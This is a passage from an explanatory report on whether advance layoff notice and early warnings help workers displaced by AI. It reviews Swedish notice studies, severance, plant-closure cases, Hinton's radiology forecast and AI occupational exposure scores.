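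People with longer notice also found better-paid jobs. Those just over 55, who had more notice, took an average pay cut of 6.1 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for those just under 55. About nine-tenths of the difference came from better pay among people who moved directly from one job to another.

The longer entitlement was worth 1.60 months' pay over the first two calendar years after notification. Less time without a job accounted for about 0.9 months' pay (59 percent), severance for about 0.4 (27 percent) and higher pay in the new job for about 0.2 (14 percent).

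None of these gains lasted. After two years, pay and annual earnings were about the same for workers above and below 55, partly because those with shorter notice moved on to better jobs more quickly. Both groups still earned about 26.5 percent less than before the layoff. Longer notice therefore reduced losses in the first two years but did little about the lasting fall in earnings that makes displacement so costly. The Swedish result also does not support Ruhm's finding of higher pay years after the job loss.

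### Would money have done as well?

Workers over 55 received both more notice and more severance, so the comparison at 55 can't show which one helped. The economists separated the two by using the ages of co-workers, which affected a worker's severance but not their notice. Swedish unions negotiate for everyone in a layoff together. When many of those laid off are over 55 and entitled to long notice, the union seems to get better severance for the younger workers too.

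A worker whose laid-off colleagues were all over 55 received about 30,000 kronor more in severance than one whose colleagues were all younger, with little difference in notice. That is roughly a month's salary. The effects on pay in the new job can then be written as two equations, where N is the effect of one month's notice and S is the effect of 1,000 kronor in severance:

- being over 55: 2.59 × N + 18.5 × S = 3.5 percent
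- having only co-workers over 55: 0.78 × N + 30.4 × S = −0.2 percent

Solving the equations shows that each extra month of notice raised pay in the next job by about 1.7 percent (N), which matches the published estimate. The effect of severance on that pay (S) is too small to distinguish from zero.

Each month of notice also reduced time without a job by about 0.6 months, while 30,000 kronor of severance increased it by about 1.5 months. Severance helps people afford a longer search, but unlike notice, it doesn't let them search while still employed. People who accept severance may also be the ones who would have used notice least, like Dana's colleague with the family business.

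The estimate for severance is less reliable than the one for notice. On the usual test of an instrument's strength, the instrument for notice scores 90, but the one for severance scores only 8, below the common threshold of 10. The figures for time without a job also don't quite add up. An extra 2.6 months' notice should reduce it by 1.6 months and the extra severance should add back 0.9, for a net reduction of 0.7 months, but the observed reduction was 1.2 months. Some of these estimates use different samples, which may explain the gap. An earlier study by Card, Chetty and Weber found a much smaller delay of only ten days for two months' severance. There is good evidence that severance doesn't improve the next job, but a month's severance probably doesn't keep people out of work for an extra month and a half.

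Employers that break the WARN Act's notice rules can owe workers back pay, which is much like severance. If the Swedish results apply, that money compensates workers for lost wages but doesn't give them the better chance of moving straight into a good job that notice would have given them.

### Is it easier to find a job from a job?

Notice gives workers more time to search for a job, and Swedish data suggest that searching while still employed is also 12 to 29 percent more effective than searching while unemployed. Cederlöf and colleagues measured this in three ways.

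In the comparison of notice and severance, an extra month of notice reduced workers' contacts with the public employment service by 8.7 percent, while their rate of finding jobs rose by a statistically insignificant 2.5 percent. If those contacts measure job search, each unit of search led to about 12 percent more job-finding (1.025 / 0.913 = 1.12). But people have to register with the service to claim unemployment benefits, and those who still have a job have less reason to contact it, so some of the apparent fall in search may only be a fall in contacts. On the other hand, the workers with more notice also found better-paid jobs, which this calculation ignores.

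The economists also used Sweden's Labour Force Survey, which interviews the same people for eight quarters in a row. They looked at people who had been both employed and unemployed during that time, so that differences between employed and unemployed people couldn't explain the result. Using more search methods raised a person's chance of finding a new job by 25 percent more when they were employed than when they were unemployed. This comparison doesn't account for why someone searched harder in one quarter than in another.

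To deal with that, they used rules that change how hard people search. Employed workers searched less when the rules entitled them to longer notice, and unemployed workers searched more when a cap reduced their benefits relative to their old pay. Searching raised the chance of finding a job in the next month by 20.7 percentage points for employed workers and 16.1 points for unemployed ones, a ratio of 1.29. The three estimates have different weaknesses but agree fairly closely, so a modest advantage for employed searchers is believable.

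That advantage helps only people who use the time to search. About 10 percent of workers were looking for another job well before a layoff. The share rose when their employer first reported that a layoff was coming and reached about 30 percent when they received individual notice. Most workers on notice were therefore not actively searching in a given month. People with long notice also searched less intensely during the first six months than people with short notice, presumably because they were in less of a hurry.

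### What employers lose during the notice period

Workers on notice produced about 37 percent less than before, according to the Swedish estimate. It comes from 3,218 layoff events at companies that had laid no one off for at least two years. The economists compared companies that had notified similar shares of their staff but kept the notified workers on for different lengths of time, to see whether revenue per worker fell more where those workers stayed longer.

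Companies can shorten notice when they expect it to be costly, which would make the estimated loss too small. To correct for this, the economists also used Sweden's notice rules and its rule that the newest employees must be laid off first to predict how long the workers would stay. The two estimates with this correction were both about 46 percent, and the two without it were about 28 percent. The 37 percent figure is the average of all four.

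Three other studies also found large falls in output or attendance, although none of them looked at quite the same situation.

*Downsizing Announcements, Job Security Perceptions, and Worksite Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2021) comes closest, because it studied workers who were facing the loss of their jobs. In a chain of 193 bakery shops, sales fell by 26 percent in shops where the company announced a closure and by 7 percent where it announced a sale to another operator, though some customers may also have gone elsewhere. An earlier version, *The Effect of Announced Downsizing on Workplace Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2016), found that sales fell more in shops with more permanent staff, even though those workers were at much lower risk of unemployment. This suggests that workers were reacting to a broken expectation of security as well as to the risk of unemployment.

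*The Hidden Costs of Dismissal* (Alfitian and Vogelsang, 2022) studied absence among 3,340 people who left a German supermarket chain between 2014 and 2019. In the month after receiving notice, dismissed employees were 43 percentage points more likely to be absent on a given day than two months earlier, when about 7 percent were absent. If absent staff produce nothing, this alone would cut their output by almost half. But these employees were dismissed because the company judged them unable to do the work, and half had been there for three months or less. They may have felt more aggrieved, and less attached to the company, than someone like Dana would.

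Employees who left by mutual agreement became 11 percentage points less likely to be absent. These agreements typically include severance and sometimes a promise of a good reference. Absence did not surge even when the employer had proposed the agreement, so an employer may be able to avoid much of the cost by negotiating. But the company may have chosen to offer agreements to people it expected to cooperate.

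*How Costly is Turnover?* (Kuhn and Yu, 2019) uses daily sales from 118 menswear shops in China, where employees had to give two weeks' notice before quitting. Team sales fell by about 17 percent around the time of notice and by 21 percent in the last four days. In a shop with three sales staff, 21 percent of sales is more than half of one person's sales. The drop in the last few days probably reflects lower effort, which could also happen in a layoff. The earlier drop seems to come partly from colleagues helping to recruit a replacement, and an insurer replacing staff with AI would not have that cost.

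Longer notice also delays layoffs. An employer can meet a longer notice requirement by telling workers sooner or by letting them go later. In Sweden, employers hardly changed when they told workers, so the extra 1.3 months that people stayed came mostly from later layoffs. One reason may be the rule that the newest employees must go first, which makes it hard to notify long-serving employees before everyone else.

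In the study, workers over 55 had more paid time after hearing about their layoffs than younger colleagues did, but they did not hear earlier. The results are therefore stronger evidence for keeping people on the payroll while they look for work than for telling them earlier about a job that will end on the same date.

### Do the gains exceed the costs?

To compare workers' gains with employers' costs, Cederlöf and colleagues express both in months of the worker's pay. They leave out severance because it only moves money from the employer to the worker.

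| Item | Calculation | Months of pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers' gain, without severance | 1.60 × (1 − 0.274) | +1.16 |
| Output lost during notice | 0.37 × 1.32 | −0.49 |
| Output lost because of delayed layoffs | 0.29 × 1.32 | −0.38 |
| Net gain | | +0.29 |

The 1.32 is the number of extra months people stayed with their old employer. The cost of each month's delay, 0.29 months' pay, comes from 862 workplaces that had two rounds of layoffs a few months apart. The least senior person laid off in the second round would have been next to go in the first. Leaving about four months later reduced that person's earnings from new jobs by 1.21 months' pay in the year after the first round was announced, or 0.29 for each month of delay.

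The net gain has a standard error of 0.35, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.4 months' pay to a gain of about one month. The net gain also depends on which estimate of lost output is right, and drops to 0.17 months' pay if output falls by 46 percent rather than 37. The workers clearly benefited, but the study doesn't establish whether the economy as a whole did.

The government probably gained as well. Higher output would bring in more tax and shorter unemployment would reduce benefit payments, for a combined gain of about 0.41 months' pay per notified worker. This estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.24.

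Employers bear most of the cost, at least at first. In the model, they eventually pass it on to workers by offering lower wages. If they can't lower wages, they may hire fewer people. The calculation includes neither effect. The economists also estimate that giving the longer notice in all job separations would raise total labour income by 0.25 percent, but this assumes everyone benefits equally, including people who quit because they have already found something better.

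Severance is supposed to keep costs down by letting employers avoid notice when it would be especially expensive, but this works only if they have the money. Companies with plenty of cash paid about a month's extra severance to workers entitled to longer notice, while companies short of cash paid little or none. A profitable company that replaces staff with AI should be able to pay, and it may often prefer to. Stockholm University's *Longer layoff notices boost job quality and cut unemployment, but hurt productivity* (2024) suggests that fast-growing industries may find severance especially attractive compared with notice. Their workers would then get the money but not the help that notice gives them in finding a better job.

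### Would notice help as much in layoffs caused by AI?

The model fits AI layoffs well in one respect, because an insurer that has tested an AI agent and signed a contract for it knows much more about the future of Dana's job than she does and has little reason to tell her. The cost of telling her depends on how ready the AI agent is. If the agent can already answer most calls, the insurer loses little when she spends an afternoon on job applications. If the insurer needs its representatives until the day of the switch, lower effort and early departures could be expensive.

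The estimates are harder to apply to other workers. The Swedish workers were in their fifties, and the longer notice went to those with at least ten years' service, who may have benefited especially from the extra time. Dana would have met neither condition. The Swedish data don't show whether a 25-year-old representative with a year's service would gain very little because they could find another job quickly, or a lot because they had no savings.

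The amount of notice also differed greatly. Swedish workers went from about 6.7 months to 9.3, while an American worker might go from nothing to two months. Jones and Kuhn found that short notice brought most of the benefit in Ontario, which suggests that the first two months could be worth more than the eighth and ninth. It would therefore be a mistake to double the 1.7 percent and expect Dana's next job to pay 3.4 percent more.

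Sweden's unions and unemployment benefits matter too. Eligible workers could claim 80 percent of their previous earnings, up to a cap, for 60 weeks, so time on notice replaced time on fairly generous benefits. Where benefits are lower, avoiding a month of unemployment is worth more to the worker. But American workers without a union would have nobody to negotiate severance for them, and the model depends on such negotiation to limit wasteful notice.

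The study includes only layoffs of five or more people, so it doesn't cover workers who lose their jobs one at a time, as might happen at a company that uses AI to cut a few posts each month. Individual layoffs could be harder to recover from if other employers suspect that the person was let go for poor performance, but someone laid off alone doesn't have to compete with former colleagues for the same vacancies.

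The biggest uncertainty is how much notice helps if many employers cut the same kind of job at once. The Swedish study compares people of slightly different ages who were looking for work in the same labour market, so it can't show what notice is worth when the whole market gets worse.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much notice helps workers. Suppose a worker has a chance p of finding a job in each period of search, whether or not she is still employed. Without notice she has one period to search, so her chance of finding a job is p. With notice she has two, so her chance is p + (1 − p) × p. Notice therefore raises her chance by p × (1 − p). If p is 50 percent, the gain is 25 percentage points. If AI has reduced openings so much that p is 10 percent, the gain is only 9 points. The gain is also 9 points if p is 90 percent, because she would very likely have found a job without notice.

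So notice helps most when jobs are neither plentiful nor very scarce. If call centres everywhere are shrinking, notice would mainly give Dana two more months' wages.

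## Does a warning given years ahead help?

The insurer's forecast of March 2027 would give Dana about 20 months' warning, but researchers have not shown that a warning this early raises anyone's later earnings. They have shown that people who expect to lose their jobs cut their spending, and that people who learn how much of their occupation machines could do say they are more willing to train. The closest evidence on earnings comes from men who left their employers in the last six months before a mass layoff.

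### How much do workers already foresee?

An early warning adds little if workers can already see the layoff coming. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, tested whether they can, using 26,640 responses to an American survey of people mostly over 50. Interviewers asked respondents for the percent chance that they would lose their job in the next 12 months, and recorded in later interviews who did.

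On average, people put their chance of losing their job at 15.7 percent, but only 3.1 percent lost it. People may be too pessimistic, although errors in answering also push up the average when an event is rare. The answers still had some predictive value. Among people with similar jobs and backgrounds, those whose answer was 10 points higher were 0.8 percentage points more likely to lose their job.

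Hendren estimates that workers get roughly 80 percent of their information about a coming job loss in the last year before unemployment, and only 10 percent in the year before that. An accurate warning two years ahead would therefore be news to most people.

People do act on the little they know about future job loss. In a separate survey of American households, some households cut food spending by 2.7 percent relative to others between two years and one year before their head became unemployed. The head still had a job and the household's income had not fallen. The cut is about $200 a year on the average food budget of $7,314. Food spending fell by another 7 to 8 percent when unemployment began.

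The early cut may be small because few people know they will lose their jobs. If households learn a tenth of what there is to know in that year, and cut spending in proportion to what they learn, someone who became certain of losing their job would cut food spending by about 27 percent (2.7 / 0.10). This rough extrapolation suggests that people would respond strongly to an early warning they believed.

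Families also look for other income. Spouses of people who put their risk of job loss above 50 percent were about 2 percentage points more likely to have started working than spouses of people who put it at zero. On average, 3.9 percent of spouses started working. The response was just as strong among people who went on to keep their jobs, so families also prepare for layoffs that never come. Those that prepare by saving lose fairly little, because they still have the money.

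### Do people who leave early do better?

In *Displaced workers, early leavers, and re-employment wages*, a preliminary working paper, Bowlus and Vilhuber (2002) start from the lowest wage a worker would accept. While Dana feels secure, she has no reason to take a job that pays less than her current $39,680. If she hears that layoffs are coming, she might accept $38,000, and if she is already unemployed, she might accept $33,000. People who leave a shrinking company early should therefore earn more in their next jobs than similar colleagues who wait.

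They tested this prediction with payroll records from two American states in the 1990s. At companies that had lost more than 30 percent of their peak workforce at once, they compared 8,811 men who had left up to two quarters earlier with 60,222 who were still there at the time. They measured how each man's earnings changed from a year before the mass layoff to a year after he left. Earnings rose by about 17 percentage points more for the early leavers. The gap grew to roughly 30 percent after adjusting for experience and for how well each company paid.

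It is unclear how much of this gap comes from knowing about the layoff. The records don't show who knew, or even who quit and who was dismissed. People tend to leave when they have a good offer, so early leavers would look successful even if none of them had heard a rumour. The early leavers also started from much lower pay, about $8,000 a quarter compared with $11,200 for the other group, and still earned less than that group a year after leaving.

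The men in the sample were also unusually fortunate. The sample includes only men who had steady work again within about a year, and 28 percent of those present at the layoff had gone back to the same employer. Average earnings rose in both groups, whereas Jacobson and colleagues found losses in Pennsylvania.

Even if leaving early raises pay, the finding covers a lead of six months at most. Part of the advantage may also come from applying before colleagues do. If the insurer warns all 200 representatives on the same day, none of them gets a head start on the others, though they may get one on people from other call centres.

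### What workers say when they learn that their occupation is at risk

Experiments come closer to testing a long-range warning, because researchers can choose at random who receives it. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner surveyed 3,012 employed people in Germany in May and June 2022 for *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023). They told a randomly chosen group what percentage of their occupation's core tasks machines could already do, using figures from the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency.

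About two-thirds of the respondents underestimated that percentage. The error was largest in occupations where machines could do at least half the tasks. The median guess there was 30 percent, while the median official figure was 75 percent.

| Outcome | Average without the information | Change, all workers | Change, highly automatable occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated chance of further training within two years | 40.7% | +2.3 points | +4.6 points |
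| Stated chance of retraining for a new occupation within two years | 27.1% | +3.4 points | +5.2 points |
| Share of wage they would give up while training | 9.6% | +1.3 points | +2.6 points |
| Index of worries about their working future | 0 | +0.10 standard deviations | +0.16 standard deviations |

The question about further training covered only courses of at least 120 hours, which are a substantial commitment. If the insurer's 200 representatives responded like the Germans in highly automatable occupations, and did what they said, about nine more of them would take such a course.

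Lergetporer and colleagues did not measure whether anyone took a course, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect on actual training. At the end of the survey, everyone could ask for information about courses and funding, and those who had learned their occupation's score were no more likely to do so than the others. Nearly half of all respondents said that money or lack of support from their employer kept them from training, and about a third mentioned time. A warning would not remove these obstacles. The informed group also did not choose safer occupations when asked what they would retrain for, perhaps because they knew as little about the risks in other occupations as they had about their own.

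American workers responded differently. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 people and told some of them how workers in their occupation rated their own risk of losing their jobs to automation within ten years. This did not change people's intentions to retrain or switch occupations. Those who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought became more likely to say they would join a union, and they favoured higher taxes and more generous government payments. The Americans may have responded differently because they were already worried, putting their own risk at 35 percent on average, and because they were told about a risk without any suggestion of what other work to move into.

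Heß and Miano (2026), in *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility*, tested a warning that also suggested occupations to move to. They surveyed 4,506 full-time German workers aged 20 to 50, first contacted in November 2024. One group read that automation and AI were increasing the risk of displacement, then saw what share of the tasks machines could do in their own occupation and in two similar, better-paid ones. This raised their stated chance of looking for work in the suggested occupations within a year by 4.8 percentage points, from a base of about 14 percent. Nine months later the difference was 8.1 points.

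An effect that lasts nine months is encouraging, since people have usually forgotten a survey by then. But only 218 people received this information on its own, and about 80 of them answered the second survey if their response rate matched everyone else's. Another group received the same warning along with facts about the training and licences the new occupations required. Nine months later, they were less than one point more likely to plan a search than people who had received no information. It's hard to see why those facts would cancel the warning's effect, so chance probably explains much of the pattern.

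People who received only facts about training and licences, with no warning, were 3.4 points more likely to plan a search when first surveyed. Telling workers which jobs they could already do may therefore help almost as much as telling them that their own job is at risk. Heß and Miano have so far reported only intentions. They can link the answers to official employment records, which should eventually show who changed occupation.

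Employers may respond as well. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (*Beliefs about Bots*, 2025) told German tax advisers how automatable the occupations in their firms were. The share of advisers planning more training for their staff rose by about 5 percentage points, from 76 percent, while near-term hiring plans did not change. The chance they gave of changing occupation themselves rose by only 1.4 points.

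Better information may also make workers less worried. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in Germany and the United States scientific findings about automation's likely effects on the labour market, and their concerns fell. An early version of the study found no change in what people planned to do about work.

None of these experiments told people what their own employer planned, so a believable forecast from the insurer might influence Dana more than these results suggest. Researchers have registered a field experiment, *Adapting to AI* (2026), on whether information about AI and job prospects affects American undergraduates' educational decisions. It could provide the evidence on actual choices that the surveys lack.

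### Closures announced years ahead

Two coal-fired power stations in Australia's Latrobe Valley, Hazelwood and Yallourn, offer a comparison between short and long notice. Hazelwood's owner announced in November 2016 that the station would close the following March. A rule adopted in 2018 now requires large generators to give at least three years' notice, mainly so that the electricity market has time to replace them. Yallourn's owner announced in 2021 that the station would close in 2028.

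Hazelwood's workers had about five months' notice. The state of Victoria persuaded the valley's three other generating companies to join a scheme to redeploy the workers, but according to the World Resources Institute's *Australia's Latrobe Valley*, the companies agreed only in March 2017, the month the station closed. Ninety workers found lasting jobs through the scheme. Longer notice would at least have allowed the companies to finish negotiating before people were out of work.

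By 2019, up to 74 percent of the former workers either had a job or were not looking for one. That figure includes retirees, so the share back in work was lower. The Net Zero Economy Authority (2026), an Australian government agency, reports that 26 percent were still unemployed three years after the closure. This may be the same estimate, since the two figures add up to 100 percent. Neither source reports what the re-employed workers earned.

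These results also reflect substantial public help. In response to the closure, the state invested A$1.6 billion in the region, where unemployment fell from 8 percent to 5.7 percent within two years. *After the Hazelwood coal fired power station closure* (Wiseman, Workman and colleagues, 2020) describes promising early progress. Workers with the same five months' notice but no such investment might have done much worse.

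Yallourn is still open, so nobody can yet compare its workers' outcomes with Hazelwood's. But long notice makes it easier to shrink a workforce without layoffs, because an employer with several years to plan can time its cuts to match retirements. That is hardly possible in five months. The Net Zero Economy Authority expects the valley to lose about 650 fossil fuel jobs by 2035 and expects 350 of those workers to retire, which would leave about 300 who have to find other work.

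But notice doesn't create jobs. Five years after the Yallourn announcement, the Mining and Energy Union's *Joint Unions Submission Yallourn COI Consultation* (2026) asked for the closure to be tied to guaranteed opening dates for new projects with secure, well-paid work. The unions called existing efforts to bring industry to the region insufficient and ineffective. The Net Zero Economy Authority believes local demand for workers is high enough to absorb those who will lose their jobs. Both could be right if the available jobs pay less than power station jobs.

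A power station's closing date is also much easier to announce than the date when AI will be able to do a particular job, because the station's owners choose when to close it, even if they later postpone the closure. The insurer has no such control over when an AI agent will become good enough to handle difficult calls.

### The radiologists who were still needed

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. His advice was unusually specific for an occupational forecast, and it affected medical students most.

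Many students were paying attention to predictions like this one. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit et al., 2020) surveyed 484 students, and 49 percent said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong et al., 2019) found that about a sixth of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said AI would keep them from doing so. Both surveys measured what students said about their careers, and neither can separate Hinton's influence from that of everything else students had heard about AI.

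Demand for radiologists did not collapse. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, that vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

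The timing of a warning matters a great deal to a student. An American who finished medical school in 2016 and trained in radiology would have qualified around 2021, when Hinton's five years were up, and entered a strong job market. Even if AI does eventually reduce the number of radiologists, that student will have had years of high pay first. Nobody has measured how the false alarm affected students who avoided radiology, though some probably chose other specialties that pay just as well. Patients could have lost more, because if training programmes had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals would have had no newly trained radiologists to fill their vacancies.

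### When is an uncertain warning worth acting on?

How likely a job loss has to be before a worker should respond depends on what the response costs. Suppose Dana could leave now for a secure job that pays $4,000 a year less. If she stays and is laid off, she loses $9,920 a year, which is the 25 percent loss that Jacobson and colleagues estimated. If she cares only about average earnings over the same period, leaving makes sense when

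chance of layoff × $9,920 > $4,000,

or when the chance is above about 40 percent. An evening course that costs $1,000 and would save her $5,000 after a layoff is worth taking if the chance is above 20 percent. Saving some of her pay makes sense at almost any level of risk.

The insurer's forecast could lead Dana to the wrong choice even if it is accurate. She hears that 200 jobs will become 100 and may conclude that she has a 50 percent chance of being laid off, in which case she should leave. But 40 of her colleagues will quit or retire, so the insurer will lay off 60 of the remaining 160. If she intends to stay and is as likely to be picked as anyone else, her chance is 37.5 percent, and she should take the course and keep her job. A workforce forecast would be much more useful to her if it separated expected layoffs from jobs the insurer expects to cut by not replacing people who leave.

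## Can measures of AI exposure tell which jobs will be lost?

An AI exposure score can show roughly which occupations AI might change, but it is a poor guide to who will lose a job. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the most exposed fifth of American occupations grew by about 4 percent in a large sample of companies, compared with 6 percent across all occupations. The scores have been a better guide for workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment in exposed occupations has fallen well behind, though it is unclear how much of that is due to AI.

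### Scoring an occupation by hand

Researchers usually build a score by splitting an occupation into tasks, rating how far AI could help with each one, and adding up the ratings:

exposure = sum over all tasks of (weight of the task × rating of the task),

where the weights add up to 1. Most take the tasks from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists about 19,000 tasks for about 1,000 occupations.

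Two well-known scores from before ChatGPT were based on occupations or abilities rather than tasks. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had experts judge whether computers could take over the occupations the experts felt sure about, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to other occupations. In 2021 Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published an index that linked what AI systems could do to the abilities each occupation requires.

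Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the score that most later work builds on. The researchers, most of them at the developer OpenAI, considered whether a large language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for a task without lowering the quality. They gave each task one of three ratings:

- E0: the model would not save that much time
- E1: the model could do so on its own, through an interface like ChatGPT
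- E2: the model could do so only with additional software, such as a tool that searches a company's records

If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those ratings, the three versions of the score are

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2.

Tasks that O*NET calls core count twice as much toward the score as supplemental ones. O*NET OnLine lists 13 tasks for customer-service representatives like Dana, and an older edition of the database marks seven of them as core. Each core task therefore makes up 10 percent of the score and each supplemental task 5 percent. The ratings below are illustrative.

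| Task | Weight | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk to customers to give information, take orders or hear complaints | 10% | E2 |
| Keep records of inquiries and complaints | 10% | E1 |
| Check that earlier problems are now fixed | 10% | E2 |
| Contact customers about inquiries or claims | 10% | E1 |
| Work out charges and collect payments | 10% | E2 |
| Fill in contracts, address changes and cancellations | 10% | E2 |
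| Refer unresolved complaints to other departments | 10% | E0 |
| Exchange goods, refund money or adjust bills | 5% | E0 |
| Decide whether an insurance policy covers a loss | 5% | E2 |
| Sell additional services or products | 5% | E2 |
| Compare disputed goods with orders and invoices | 5% | E0 |
| Gather information to judge whether a complaint is valid | 5% | E2 |
| Recommend improvements to products or service | 5% | E1 |

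E1 is 25 percent and E2 is 55 percent, so α is 0.25, β is 0.525 and ζ is 0.80. All three are well above the averages from Eloundou and colleagues' human raters (0.14, 0.30 and 0.46).

The example also shows how much the score depends on judgment. Dana probably spends most of her day talking to customers, but that task counts no more than filling in forms. A rater who labeled it E1 would raise α from 0.25 to 0.35. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 agreed on about 81 percent of ratings for α, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. Agreement was high because most tasks are not directly exposed, so two raters who usually answer "no" will match most of the time. The human raters knew language models well but were often unfamiliar with the occupations they rated.

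The ratings are also out of date. Raters had to assume a model that could take in only about 2,000 words at a time, which is why reading an insurance policy gets an E2. Current models can read the whole policy. If every E2 task in the table became an E1, α would rise to 0.80 without any change in Dana's job.

Even a perfect rating would measure only time saved. An E1 means Dana could do the task in half the time with AI, but she might still have to do it. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, and they did not predict when companies would adopt it.

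### Scores based on actual use

Newer scores start from what people do with AI rather than from what a rater thinks it could do. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed about 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. They used a language model to match each conversation to some of the 332 work activities in O*NET, such as providing information to customers. An occupation's score is

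sum over its activities of (weight × completion rate × scope),

leaving out any activity that accounts for less than 0.05 percent of use. The completion rate is how often the AI finished what the user wanted. Scope is the share of conversations in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If an activity makes up 10 percent of an occupation, the AI completes it 80 percent of the time and scope is 50 percent, it adds 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.04 to the score. The researchers calculate one score for what users were trying to do and another for what the AI did, and average the two.

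The Microsoft scores are useful for ranking occupations but not for estimating what share of a job AI can do, because they depend heavily on the 0.05 percent cut-off. The conversations also come from a free consumer chatbot, so a call centre that runs an AI agent on its own phone lines would not appear in them.

In 2026, Anthropic published a measure that comes closer to measuring replacement. Its "observed exposure" counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible and people use Claude, Anthropic's model, for it often enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. Anthropic then averages the tasks, weighted by their share of the working day. If Dana spends 40 percent of her time talking to customers, that task would add 0.40 to her occupation's score if AI handled the conversations and 0.20 if it only suggested replies.

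By this measure, computer programmers are the most exposed at 75 percent. Customer-service representatives come second, ahead of data entry keyers at 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have a score of zero.

Actual use of AI is far below feasible use. In computer and mathematical occupations, the feasibility score is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. The law, the need for a person to check the work, or missing software can all prevent people from using AI for a feasible task. Observed exposure is also too low wherever employers use a competitor's model.

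### How well do the scores agree?

The newer scores agree fairly well on which occupations are exposed. The correlation between Microsoft's score and the one from Eloundou and colleagues is 0.73, so either accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Anthropic found that Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97 percent of the tasks it observed as feasible. This gives those 2023 ratings some support, but Anthropic's measure of observed exposure is partly built from them, so it is not an independent check.

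The older scores agree less with newer ones. Eloundou and colleagues found that, after allowing for several other measures, their score had a slightly negative relationship with Frey and Osborne's 2013 score and almost none with an early version of Felten's. They attribute the negative relationships to physical work, which machines might take over but language models can't. Warnings based on the 2013 score would have gone to quite different workers than warnings based on a score made ten years later.

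Studies also differ on how exposure relates to pay. Eloundou and colleagues found more exposure in better-paid occupations, and in Anthropic's analysis the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more than those with no exposure. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between exposure and wages.

Exposure scores could agree with one another without predicting job losses. Anthropic compared its measure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections and found that each additional 10 percentage points of exposure went with 0.6 points less projected growth over ten years. The feasibility score alone had no such relationship. But the projections are themselves forecasts, and Anthropic notes that the government's past forecasts added little to what extending existing trends would have predicted. Anthropic also cites a well-known attempt to measure which jobs could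 move abroad, which identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known test of exposure measures against actual employment uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16 percent in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Experienced workers had no such decline.

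The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* follows 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of companies up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into fifths by β score. Since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the other three (89 / 110 ≈ 0.81). By the same method, the shortfall in July 2025 was 15 percent.

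Companies seem to have created this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. So the people affected were mostly applicants, whom a layoff notice would not have reached.

The economists also used Anthropic's data to separate AI use that automates a task from use that assists a worker. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation, while assisting use had no clear relationship with employment. For workers aged 41 and over, assisting use was associated with slightly higher growth. A score that combines both kinds of use loses useful information.

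The score was only moderately accurate even for young workers. Their employment rose in about 30 percent of occupations in the most exposed fifth and about 60 percent of those in the least exposed fifth. If the two groups contain similar numbers of occupations, predicting that employment would fall throughout the most exposed group and rise throughout the least exposed group would have been right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

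### Did AI cause the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect. Education is the most serious alternative explanation. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 18 percentage points, but it shrank to 9 when the economists adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. In a larger sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, and it was no longer statistically significant.

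It isn't clear which figure is better. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may be less well prepared, in which case the smaller figure, which adjusts for education, is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is especially good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of that effect.

The timing is also a problem. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the others up to mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. Part of that fall is the end of a pandemic boom, and a separate study by Morgan Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT existed. But the boom's gains had gone by November 2022, and the gap kept growing for more than three years afterwards, which the end of the boom alone should not have caused.

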